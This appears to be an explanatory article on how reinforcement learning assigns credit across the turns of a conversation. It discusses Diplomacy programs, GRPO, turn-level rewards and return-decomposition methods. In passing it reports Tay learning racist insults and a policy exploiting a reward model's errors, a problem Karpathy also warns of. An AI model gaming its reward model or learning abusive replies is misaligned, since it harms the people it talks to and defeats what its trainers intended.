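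In a conversation, a pushy reply may make a sale more likely but leave the customer less trusting. The reply earns positive credit for the sale and negative credit for trust, so whether its overall credit is positive or negative depends on how the two are weighted. Using only one measure simplifies the calculation but can lead the system to learn unwanted behavior. In the Quanta article, Domingos gave the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to engage people. He said that Tay learned that racist insults engaged people best, and that Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

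### An opponent that a copy can replace

Self-play supplies an equal opponent. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods are also guaranteed in theory to reach, with enough computation, a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This includes people who play nothing like the copies it trained against.

This guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation, such as Diplomacy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, by self-play to play Diplomacy without messages. In a two-player version, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. They then trained it on the seven-player game and put one copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. DORA scored 11%, below the 14.3% (one seventh)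 that an equal player would score. When they put one SearchBot among six copies of DORA, SearchBot scored 1.1%.

Their explanation is that players in the seven-player game have to coordinate. If two allies attack a territory together, one must move in while the other supports exactly that move. It may not matter which ally does which, as long as they agree. DORA had learned one set of conventions and SearchBot another. Copies of DORA from two separate training runs also coordinated poorly, and one copy from either run scored only 3% to 8% against six from the other. The credit that a move earns in games among copies can therefore be wrong in games with unfamiliar players, because a supporting order is worthless if the ally makes a different move.

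Language makes this worse, because it consists almost entirely of conventions. In 2018 Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, suggested to Quanta that dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that a program learning from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English. Today's language models start with English because they learn from human text. But when a model trains by talking to a copy of itself, the copy can still respond differently from the customer it stands in for, which is also the main worry about user simulators.

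Meta's Cicero, which played Diplomacy with full negotiation in English, relied on human data to stay compatible with people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, had records of 125,261 games, about 40,000 of which included messages, 12.9 million in all. From these they trained one model to imitate how people move and another to imitate how they write. When Cicero predicts or improves a player's policy π, it looks for a high value of

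u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected score, τ is the policy that imitates people, and KL measures how far π departs from τ. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to human play and gives the score less weight. Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, more than twice its opponents' average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

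Cicero succeeded in conversation with people playing Diplomacy, but its reinforcement learning gave credit to moves rather than messages. Simulating negotiations during training would have taken a huge amount of computation, so Cicero learned the value of positions from games without negotiation. During play, it planned its moves first, then wrote messages to fit them. It also predicted how the players would move after each candidate message and discarded messages that lowered its own expected score. Diplomacy experts preferred the messages it kept to those it discarded 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Cicero's predictions covered only the current turn, so it did not estimate how a message might affect an alliance three turns later.

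In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much talking contributed. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Depending on the game, these three sent messages in Cicero's full English, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centers (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8. The copies may have had little need to talk, since they already planned alike.

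The researchers also ran 24 games with two to four people each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they were planning, so the researchers could see when a suggestion had changed somebody's mind. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from one person to another. The program that detected these cases made some errors, but the difference is large. Cicero probably won mostly because of its moves, which the researchers could not have learned from the final results alone. Asking for plans in advance also let them record part of the players' hidden state, which would be awkward to do with customers.

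### Cheap episodes and short lists of moves

AlphaZero played its millions of training games in hours, and the simulator for Generals.io runs more than 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor. Cicero's 40 games against people took 72 hours. At that rate, it would take more than five months to play the 2,100 games needed to measure a subtle mistake in the earlier example, which also assumed that the same position came up every time.

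A popular chatbot has many conversations, but few of them come with a reliable score. It also can't explore as freely as AlphaZero, which could try bad moves against a copy of itself without harming anyone, because a bad reply may upset a customer or give someone wrong advice.

The number of possible actions matters because advantage compares an action with its alternatives. Go has at most 362 possible actions per turn, including a pass, and AlphaZero's network gives each one a probability. A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders per turn, and the good ones may be rare. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues show a position in which only two orders by Austria would dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead makes small changes to orders that already look good. This raised its Elo rating in the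 two-player game from 927 to 1,023, while random sampling raised it only to 956.

A program can handle a very long list of actions if it can propose promising candidates and test them. A language model is good at proposing replies, but a conversation has no exact simulator like DORA's, which can work out the position that follows from each set of orders before the program scores it.

### What has changed since 2018

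Brown's objection about hidden information no longer holds for games. The Quanta article said that AI still could not beat StarCraft II, in which players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. By 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues listed StarCraft among AI's past breakthroughs, and AI has since had breakthroughs in Stratego and Generals.io. Finn's point about simulation has held up better. Sokota and colleagues recommend their approach for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", which excludes most dealings with people.

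Reinforcement learning has also spread to language models, most successfully for mathematics and code. Zhang dates this move to 2023, when researchers began to reward models simply for correct answers. These tasks share several of Go's advantages. A program can check the answer, the model can attempt the same problem as often as needed, and it can restart from any line of its solution because the text so far is nearly the whole state. The individual steps can often be checked too. Zhang describes credit assignment as largely unsolved for open-ended tasks, where even the final result is uncertain or subjective.

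Zhang also audited 42 methods to see which difficulties they were designed to address. The lack of checkable intermediate steps is explicitly addressed by 32 of them, and partial observability by 10. The audit did not measure whether the methods succeeded. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and 15 of them deal with reasoning problems in which little is hidden. The two researchers who classified the papers also agreed less on these two categories than on any of the other four. Even so, researchers seem to have put much more work into scoring steps than into the other person's hidden state.

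Like conversations, board games don't have intermediate steps that can be checked, since no referee marks a chess move as right or wrong. AlphaZero makes up for this by searching ahead from the current position, which requires restarting from exactly that position many times. A conversation with a person can't be restarted this way.

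## What happens when every turn gets the same final score?

The simplest way to train on a conversation's result is the Monte Carlo method. It gives the final score to everything the system wrote and relies on many conversations to show which choices helped.

This approach grew out of training on single replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which replies they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each whole reply a single score. According to Zhang, a typical reply in this early work was about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The usual training algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value after each token, so different tokens can get different credit.

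A critic is expensive, since it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to do without one. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as its estimate of the value. In a group of G attempts with scores R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

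A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose a system handles the same complaint eight times and succeeds three times. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Every token of every turn in an attempt gets that attempt's number. If the system insulted the customer in turn 4 of a successful conversation and apologized in turn 5, the insult and the apology both get +1.29. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem: GRPO gives credit between attempts but none within an attempt.

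GRPO is popular because it is simple and needs less memory than PPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory where PPO needs three networks, although it often uses many more attempts per task. DeepSeek applied it to writing and role-playing as well as mathematics. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) still uses GRPO with a single outcome score to train an agent that researches questions on its own.

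Even forming the group is hard with real people, because eight attempts at the same task would need eight identical customers. A company can instead use a user simulator or compare conversations with different customers. If it compares different customers, an easy-going customer raises the credit of every turn in their conversation.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This happens in less than 1% of groups when the policy succeeds half the time, in 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and in 92% when it succeeds 99% of the time. The last two figures are the same for success rates of 10% and 1%, so GRPO learns little from tasks that are very easy or very hard for the current policy. A variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses for mathematics, keeps only groups with at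 least one success and one failure.

Groups with nearly equal scores can also harm training. Training often includes regularization terms that keep the policy close to its starting point and its output varied. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that these terms have about the same strength whatever the scores are, so they dominate the update when the scores barely differ. The model then drifts toward stock reasoning that varies in wording but would fit any task.

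To test this explanation, they sorted groups by the spread of their scores and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the groups, to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The two models trained on the widest spreads solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, and the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. Dropping low-spread groups raised GRPO's success in Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the same filter lowered success from 70.9% to 67.9%, probably because the groups had similar spreads and the filter discarded useful data. The filter also lost its advantage when the researchers made the game's moves almost entirely random, since the spread then reflected luck. Differences between customers could make the spread unreliable in the same way.

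### Right on average, but noisy

As with other Monte Carlo methods of assigning credit, the effects of luck and later mistakes cancel out on average. If a system chooses at random in its third turn between asking what went wrong and quoting the returns policy, the difference between the average final scores for the two options is the effect of the choice.

GRPO's formula changes the size of this difference. The mean it subtracts includes the attempt's own score, which shrinks the average advantage by an eighth in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives more weight to rare results. A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets +1. When scores are either 0 or 1, neither step changes which of two replies in the same situation gets more credit on average.

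A conversation with a person gives only one final score, and that score is noisy. *ContextPilot* (2026) compares using the final score of one continuation with averaging the scores of several continuations from the same point. Both estimate the same quantity, but the average has less variance. If the chance of success is 50%, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.18.

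A standard formula gives the number of conversations per option that it takes to detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good options would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. If asking rather than quoting raises success from 40% to 60%, detecting the difference takes about 95 conversations per option. Detecting a rise from 49% to 51% takes about 9,800. GRPO updates the policy after every batch without testing for significance, so the policy moves partly at random while the evidence accumulates.

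This calculation assumes that the same situation keeps recurring. In practice the network has to pool similar conversations, and it may group them badly. Suppose asking what went wrong raises success by 20 points with customers who have just arrived, but lowers it by 20 points with those who have already explained twice. If the two groups are equally common and the network doesn't distinguish them, the average effect is zero, and more conversations won't help.

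Some experiments have directly measured the errors caused by uniform credit. *ForkGRPO* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining it in several passes, and estimates the chance of success at successive points in an answer. About 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers had lowered that chance, yet uniform credit would have rewarded them. The opposite mistake, punishing useful segments of failed answers, was more common. *Temporal GRPO* (2026), a robotics study, selected groups of attempts that all completed the same early stages and diverged only later. Updating on these groups with uniform credit made the robot worse at those early stages. Credit from other attempts should offset such damage in the long run, but the damage makes learning slower and less steady.

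### Is the signal 100 times worse over 100 turns?

Zhang's survey says that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn. It bases this on the variance of the whole update, which grows in proportion to the number of turns. But the noise in the credit for any one turn doesn't grow this way, because a score of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 however long the conversation is. The signal-to-noise ratio for a turn therefore depends on how much that turn can change the result. The table applies the sample-size formula to three possibilities, starting from a single choice worth 20 points.

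| How 100 turns affect the result | Effect of one choice | Conversations needed per option |
|---|---|---|
| One turn has the whole effect | 20 points | About 95 |
| Each turn explains an equal share of the variance | 2 points | About 9,800 |
| The effects of 100 good choices add up to 20 points | 0.2 points | About 980,000 |

Zhang's factor of 100 fits the middle row, if it refers to the amount of data. In the first row, the signal is no weaker than in a one-turn task, but if the learner tests all 100 turns at 5% significance, about five of the 99 irrelevant ones will seem to matter by chance. In the last row, Zhang's factor is too low by a factor of 100.

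*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, concludes that learning from the final answer alone takes about 6.7 times as many examples as learning from feedback on every step when a chain has 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many when it has 100. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes alone increases the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This rules out exponential growth, but the factor could still be 100 or 10,000 for 100 steps. The proof also assumes that the training data covers the relevant situations and actions well, which is hard to achieve in conversation.

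As evidence that the signal collapses, Zhang cites the "echo trap" that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *RAGEN*. They trained small language models on Sokoban, Frozen Lake, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and Bandit, a one-turn choice between a safe option and a risky one. The models had 3 billion parameters for WebShop and 0.5 billion for the other tasks. Each batch contained 8 starting points with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt lasted up to five turns. In Bandit and Sokoban, success rose and then collapsed. By then the models, whose reasoning had been varied early in training, were repeating the same few phrases.

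The spread of scores often fell before performance did. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average score collapsed at step 90. Removing the quarter of the data with the least varied scores kept training stable until step 140 instead of step 100, and removing half prevented the collapse. In Sokoban, the average length of the model's reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. The researchers suspect that the final score doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

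These results don't support Zhang's explanation very well. Bandit has only one turn and still collapsed, while WebShop has several and didn't. Reasoning in Bandit also shrank from 66 tokens to 18. PPO collapsed too, although its critic gives different tokens different credit. The explanation in *RAGEN-2*, that too few groups have varied scores, fits better, and this can happen in a task of any length.

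### Adding rewards for single turns

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of scoring a two-turn task. A model with 7 billion parameters had to search Wikipedia in its first turn and answer a trivia question in its second. One version of GRPO used only a score for the outcome. Another added points for the search and gave both turns the total. The third kept the two scores separate, so the search turn got credit for both the search and the answer, and the answer turn only for the answer.

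| Reward | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 4.7% |
| Outcome only | 0% |
| Outcome and search points, merged | 33.5% |
| Outcome and search points, by turn | 50.1% |

Training collapsed for the outcome-only model, which did worse than the base model and no longer earned any points for using the search tool. Comparing it with the third version mixes two changes, because the third version gets more information as well as finer credit. Comparing the last two rows is fairer. Both use the same kinds of points, so the 17-point gap between them comes mainly from which turn gets the points.

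The gain was much smaller with PPO. Wei and colleagues tested PPO on seven question-answering datasets with up to four turns, using another language model to judge each turn. Turn-level rewards raised the average share of correct answers from 43.2% to 44.7%. PPO's critic already provides some finer credit, which may be why the rewards added less. When they cut the attempts into separate one-turn training examples, the average fell to 29.3%, even with rewards for each turn. Models trained this way often earned high scores for single turns and low scores for the final answer.

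Their turn-level version of GRPO is also impractical for long conversations. It samples G alternatives at every turn but the last, so K turns require G^(K−1) attempts. With G = 8, two turns require 8 attempts, four require 512, and ten require about 134 million.

Turn-level rewards seem to matter more when a task needs more steps. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained a team of search agents with a reward for how much each turn improved the answer. Keeping only the final score lowered performance by an average of 3.91% on questions that need one fact and 15.23% on questions that combine several.

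### Does training need finer credit?

The best argument for uniform credit is that it has worked well. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through hard mathematics with GRPO and a score for whether the answer was correct, even though its solutions to competition problems average about 23,000 tokens. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Step-level feedback can still be useful. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a reward model trained on feedback about each step was clearly better at picking a correct solution out of 500 than one trained on final answers. But there the reward model was picking among finished solutions, so the policy had no chance to learn to exploit its errors.

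It may also be possible to avoid much of the problem. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text by people who planned ahead, so it may not need to discover good long-term behavior by trial and error. This works best where the text records the final outcome, which most written conversations don't. People or other models can also label which actions were useful, but that still assigns credit, using judgment instead of statistics.

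Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticized outcome-only learning in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He compared it to sucking supervision through a straw, because after minutes of work, one bit of information about the result reinforces every step, including mistakes made on the way to a correct answer. A person, he added, would review the work and sort the good parts from the bad. But he warned that when a language model grades each step, the model being trained can learn to game it.

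Experiments from 2026 support finer credit only when it is accurate and goes to the right steps. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and questions that require searching. The table shows average success over the three environments.

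| Method | Source of credit | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final score | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra attempts | Final score | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | Comparing actions taken in the same state | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| SPO-chain | New continuations from fixed points | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| SPO-tree | Branching attempts | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| CriticSearch | A language model's verdict on each action | 54.3% | 62.3% |
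| PROVER | New continuations around a chosen stretch | 59.4% | 64.4% |

PROVER, the researchers' own method, has a language model pick a stretch of a successful attempt that may have been decisive, then measures how much that stretch raised the chance of success. Most of the other methods performed about as well as GRPO for the larger model, and two did worse than GRPO for the smaller one. Giving GRPO as many extra attempts as PROVER used didn't help, so PROVER's gain doesn't come simply from more data.

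Credit can also be too fine-grained. *ProCredit* (2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters completed 8.3 percentage points more tasks with credit for each turn than with credit for each token, which did worse than plain GRPO. At 35 billion parameters, turn-level and token-level credit performed equally well. A badly designed turn reward can be worse than none. In *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), replacing uniform credit with a reward for each turn lowered the score on multi-turn tasks from 35.62 to 33.00. The formula gave a turn with a reward of 0 an advantage of +0.5 without comparing it with anything, so even mediocre turns became more likely.

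Task success can also hide how outcome-only training affects individual turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained with GRPO to write programs over several turns. Training raised its score for the whole task by 0.331 but lowered the average score of its individual steps by 0.097. The model had become better mainly at recovering from mistakes. Given the same intermediate situation, the trained model made the better choice only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted an error, it did so 67.3% of the time and went on to succeed in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

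Finer credit helped in FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of each move. On a tool-use benchmark with no such calculation, PPO and GiGPO did about as well as GRPO when the number of turns was tightly limited. Varying the number of turns allowed during training, while still scoring only the outcome, was simpler and helped in both. In FrozenLake, with a quarter of the usual turns, it raised the share of tasks that GRPO solved at least once in eight tries from 28.7% to 37.6%. A short limit leaves less room to recover, so the early choices have to be better. The same is true in conversation, where a customer may leave after the first mistake.

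## How can one score for a whole conversation be divided among its turns?

Giving each turn its own credit helps only if that credit is accurate, and most conversations end with at most one score. Asking people to rate every turn would affect their ratings. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that users asked to score each step of an interface may lose patience and then judge it more harshly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to divide the final score. They usually assume that each turn has its own reward and that these rewards add up to the score.

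If a customer gives a four-turn conversation 8 out of 10, the rewards for the turns must add up to 8. They could be 2, 2, 2 and 2, or 8, 0, 0 and 0, or 5, −3, 2 and 4. The first three can be any numbers, because the fourth can make up the difference. There are therefore infinitely many ways to divide the score, and the score alone is no reason to prefer one.

Scoring more conversations helps divide the credit if the same kinds of turns recur. Suppose a conversation with one question and one piece of advice scores 8, while one with two questions and one piece of advice scores 11. If turns of the same kind are worth the same, a question is worth 3 and the advice is worth 5. Efroni and colleagues extend this method to any number of situations and actions. They count how often each action was taken in each situation during each episode, then find the rewards that best fit all the episodes' total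 scores. The method can't separate the values of turns that always occur together. If every conversation has one greeting and one goodbye, we can learn only their combined worth from the scores. The method also depends on grouping similar turns, since real ones rarely recur exactly.

Every method therefore needs a further assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which one they make.

### Credit from changes in a prediction

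*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to read an episode step by step and, after each step, predict the final return. A step's credit is how much it changes this prediction. The network is an LSTM, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

Suppose the network predicts 6, 3, 7 and 7.5 after the system's four turns, and the customer then gives an 8. Each turn's credit is the change in the prediction, which starts at zero, so the turns get 6, −3, +4 and +0.5. RUDDER then adds a final correction of 0.5 to bring the total to 8. Most of the first turn's 6 points come from the score the network would predict for any conversation.

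RUDDER assigns credit much as temporal-difference learning does, but its network learns from the returns of finished episodes rather than from its own next prediction, so a late reward directly affects the credit given to early steps. The network's memory of earlier steps could also help it interpret an ambiguous message like "Fine, thanks."

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same under any division that preserves each episode's total. As with bonuses for progress, this protects a learner that adds up all the later rewards when it judges an action. They also prove what the ideal division looks like. On average, the reward for step *t* should be

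q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in situation *s*. With this division, the rewards still to come average zero after every action, so a learner can judge an action by its own reward. That takes accurate predictions, whereas the guarantee about the best policies holds even for a poor division.

The ideal reward still includes the effect of whatever the other person did between the two steps. If the customer reacts angrily to the first turn, the prediction falls before the second turn begins, and the second turn gets the blame. This effect cancels out when a learner compares different replies to the same message, but it makes a list of credits for one conversation misleading.

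The prediction can also change at the wrong time. If the customer's closing thanks reveal the score, the network may learn to predict it from them rather than from the turn that solved the problem. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between successive steps. Prediction errors also create false credit, as they do in temporal-difference learning.

In one test, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affected its return. RUDDER learned this task much faster than temporal-difference methods and methods that gave bonuses for progress. Results were more mixed on 52 Atari video games, where adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 23. The clearest gains came in four games that the researchers had picked for their long delays between actions and rewards.

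### Fitting the total directly

A more direct method trains a network *r* to assign each step a reward, so that the rewards in an episode add up to its score *R*. Training minimizes the average of

(R − Σ r(s_t, a_t))²

over many episodes. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, note that a sum suits measures such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products made in a given time. They call the problem ill-posed, because there are far fewer scores than steps. A network can fit the scores with rewards that are useless for training a policy.

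Randomized return decomposition picks K of the episode's T steps at random, adds up their rewards and multiplies the sum by T/K to estimate the episode's total reward. This saves computation in long episodes. Sampling also biases the method toward some divisions, as the table shows for a score of 8 over four turns.

| Rewards | Squared error using all four turns | Average squared error using random pairs |
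|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 5, −3, 2, 4 | 0 | 50.7 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 64 |

When all four turns are used to estimate the score, the divisions fit equally well. When random pairs of turns are used, an uneven division gives a different estimate for each pair, so training favors even divisions. Ren and colleagues prove that the extra error is proportional to the variance of the rewards within the episode and shrinks as K, the number of turns sampled, grows. This bias toward even credit comes from the method and would be there even if one turn had determined the whole score.

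With K = 1, each step's reward is the average score of the episodes that contain it, divided by the number of steps. This is essentially uniform redistribution, which *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) introduced as IRCR. In practice, IRCR gives each step the rescaled score of its whole episode, much like the uniform credit in GRPO.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots learning to move. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the method used 64 steps at a time. It generally learned faster than RUDDER and IRCR and ended with better policies. In most tasks, it also beat a version without the preference for even credit. But the researchers calculated each final score by adding up the simulator's rewards for single steps, so the additive assumption was true by design, and nobody knows whether it is true of a customer's rating.

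### Turns that work only together

Suppose an angry customer gives a score of 8 if the system both apologizes and offers a refund, and 2 otherwise, because an apology alone seems empty and an offer alone seems cold. If all four combinations are equally common, the best fit with a fixed reward for each action gives 3 points to the apology, 3 to the offer and 0.5 to everything else.

| System's actions | Customer's score | Best additive fit |
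|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.5 |
| Apology only | 2 | 3.5 |
| Offer only | 2 | 3.5 |
| Both | 8 | 6.5 |

A policy trained on these rewards would gain 3 points for an apology that achieves nothing by itself. Collecting more conversations would not change the fit.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes the usual assumption that a person scores an episode by judging each step independently and adding up the judgments. It proposes letting a step's reward also depend on hidden information that builds up over the episode. A reward model for dialogue can similarly take the conversation so far as input. It could then give 6 points to an offer that follows an apology and none to an offer that doesn't, which fits all four scores exactly.

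However, many other divisions now fit exactly as well. For example, the apology could get 6 points, with a penalty of 6 if no offer follows. In general, the apology can get any number of points *x*, as long as the offer after it gets 6 − *x* and leaving out the offer gets −*x*. All these divisions predict the same score for every conversation, so they cannot be told apart with any amount of data.

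The choice of *x* doesn't affect a learner that adds up all the later rewards, since the totals are the same. It can greatly affect one that evaluates each reply only by its own reward. If *x* is 0, that learner gets no reward for apologizing, so it may never reach the situation in which an offer earns 6 points.

In RUDDER's ideal division, *x* depends on what the policy currently does. If the system makes an offer after half of its apologies, an apology raises the expected score from 2 to 5, so it gets 3 points more than not apologizing. If an offer always follows, the apology gets all 6. Shapley values, which average each action's contribution over the orders in which the actions could be added, would give 3 points each to the apology and the offer. The division therefore depends on the policy or the averaging rule as well as on the customer.

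### Dividing a survey score

Two studies have tried to divide real people's scores for long conversations among the turns. Both use CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations that average 31.3 minutes and 159.4 turns. The score is each participant's answer to one question in a survey taken afterwards, which asked how positive or negative they had felt overall during the conversation.

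A person's overall feeling about a conversation is not obviously a sum of scores for its turns. If it were, a score of 80 would make each turn worth 2 points on average in a 40-turn conversation, but only 1 point in an 80-turn conversation. The scores also vary little, with about 77% of them at 70 or above on a scale that goes up to 100.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 500 conversations for training and 50 for testing. The training data for the reward model came to about 30,000 utterances, or roughly 60 for every score. To narrow down the possible divisions, they added information from the video. A program classified the listener's facial expression after each utterance, with 1 for a happy expression and 0 for anything else. Their method, GELI, trains a reward model to minimize

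λ · (error in the conversation's score) + (1 − λ) · (error in predicting the listener's expression)

It uses randomized return decomposition for the first part, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two parts. The reward model takes only text as input, so it can score replies when there is no video.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, replaces the rule about happy faces with a language model. Its method, LLM-GELI, gives OpenAI's o3-mini the whole transcript and the listener's score. The model has to assign points to each of the speaker's utterances so that the points add up to the score. One version uses only the transcript and score, while the other adds text descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze, nods and facial expressions, averaged over each utterance. A small text-only reward model then learns to predict the points.

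Both studies tested how close the sum of their reward model's predictions for a conversation was to its real score. They also tested how much higher the predicted reward was when the listener looked happy than when they did not.

| Source of the rewards | Mean squared error in the score | Extra reward when the listener looked happy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average score | 245.5 | 0 |
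| IRCR | 394.0 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | 0.003 |
| Randomized return decomposition (K = 32) | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Facial expression only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
| GELI | 176.9 | 0.063 |
| LLM-GELI, transcript only | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| LLM-GELI, with voice, gaze and face | 24.3 | 0.012 |

IRCR and RUDDER did worse than predicting the average. Randomized return decomposition did modestly better, lowering the typical error from about 16 points to 13. Lee and colleagues found that its rewards hardly varied from turn to turn, as one would expect from a method that tends to spread credit evenly.

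LLM-GELI's typical error was only about 5 points, but the comparison with the other methods may be unfair. The 2025 paper used 360 conversations for training and 40 for testing, yet its figures for the older methods match the 2024 figures to the third decimal place. The match includes the error from always predicting the average, which would normally change with the test set. The older figures therefore probably come from the earlier test set, and the new one may have been easier. Predicting the total score accurately also doesn't show that the method divides it correctly among the turns.

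GELI's extra reward for happy faces is not independent evidence either. GELI was trained on those expressions, so the result shows that it learned part of what it was taught. The multimodal version of LLM-GELI has a similar problem, since o3-mini was given descriptions of the listener's face before it assigned the points. The transcript-only version was a fairer test, but its rewards were almost unrelated to the listener's expression.

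A happy expression is also an imperfect measure of a turn's effect. Lee and colleagues asked people to read a transcript and judge whether the next utterance would make the listener feel positive. On average, their judgments differed by only 0.087 between utterances that met with happy faces and those that did not. People may smile out of politeness, or at something said earlier. A better check would be to have listeners watch the recording and mark the moments that changed how they felt, although their memories could be wrong too.

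### Did the trained systems improve?

Both studies used the reward models to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Each recruited 300 crowd workers, who read part of a conversation and several possible replies, then ticked every reply that met a given criterion. The table shows how often the workers ticked each system's reply on CANDOR conversations for two of the criteria.

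| Source of the reply | Likely to make the user feel positive, 2024 | Would talk to it again, 2024 | Likely to make the user feel positive, 2025 | Would talk to it again, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the recording | 16.3% | 17.3% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 before this training | 26.7% | 28.0% | 22.0% | 16.3% |
| Randomized return decomposition | 16.3% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Facial expression only | 25.3% | 26.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
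| GELI | 44.3% | 41.7% | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| LLM-GELI, transcript only | not tested | not tested | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| LLM-GELI, with voice, gaze and face | not tested | not tested | 23.3% | 21.3% |

Training on the survey score alone made Llama 2 worse in both studies. One of the resulting replies began "\*blinks nervously\* Totally cool, I oh, uh". Training on facial expressions alone didn't help on these criteria either, but training on both did.

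LLM-GELI did about as well as GELI on CANDOR, without needing a handwritten rule for turning expressions into rewards. Its advantage over GELI was larger on ESConv, a set of emotional support conversations. Raters marked 36% of the multimodal version's replies as likely to make the user feel positive, compared with 29% for GELI and 17% for the original model. But they found only 77% of its replies sensible, compared with 92% for the original model.

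Both groups of results come from a single training run per method. The papers' margins of error describe variation between the sets of replies that people rated, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking. The ratings also depend heavily on the setup, so only comparisons within one study are meaningful. On SODA, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5, raters felt an emotional connection to 66% of the original Llama 2's replies in the 2024 study and to 6% in the 2025 study.

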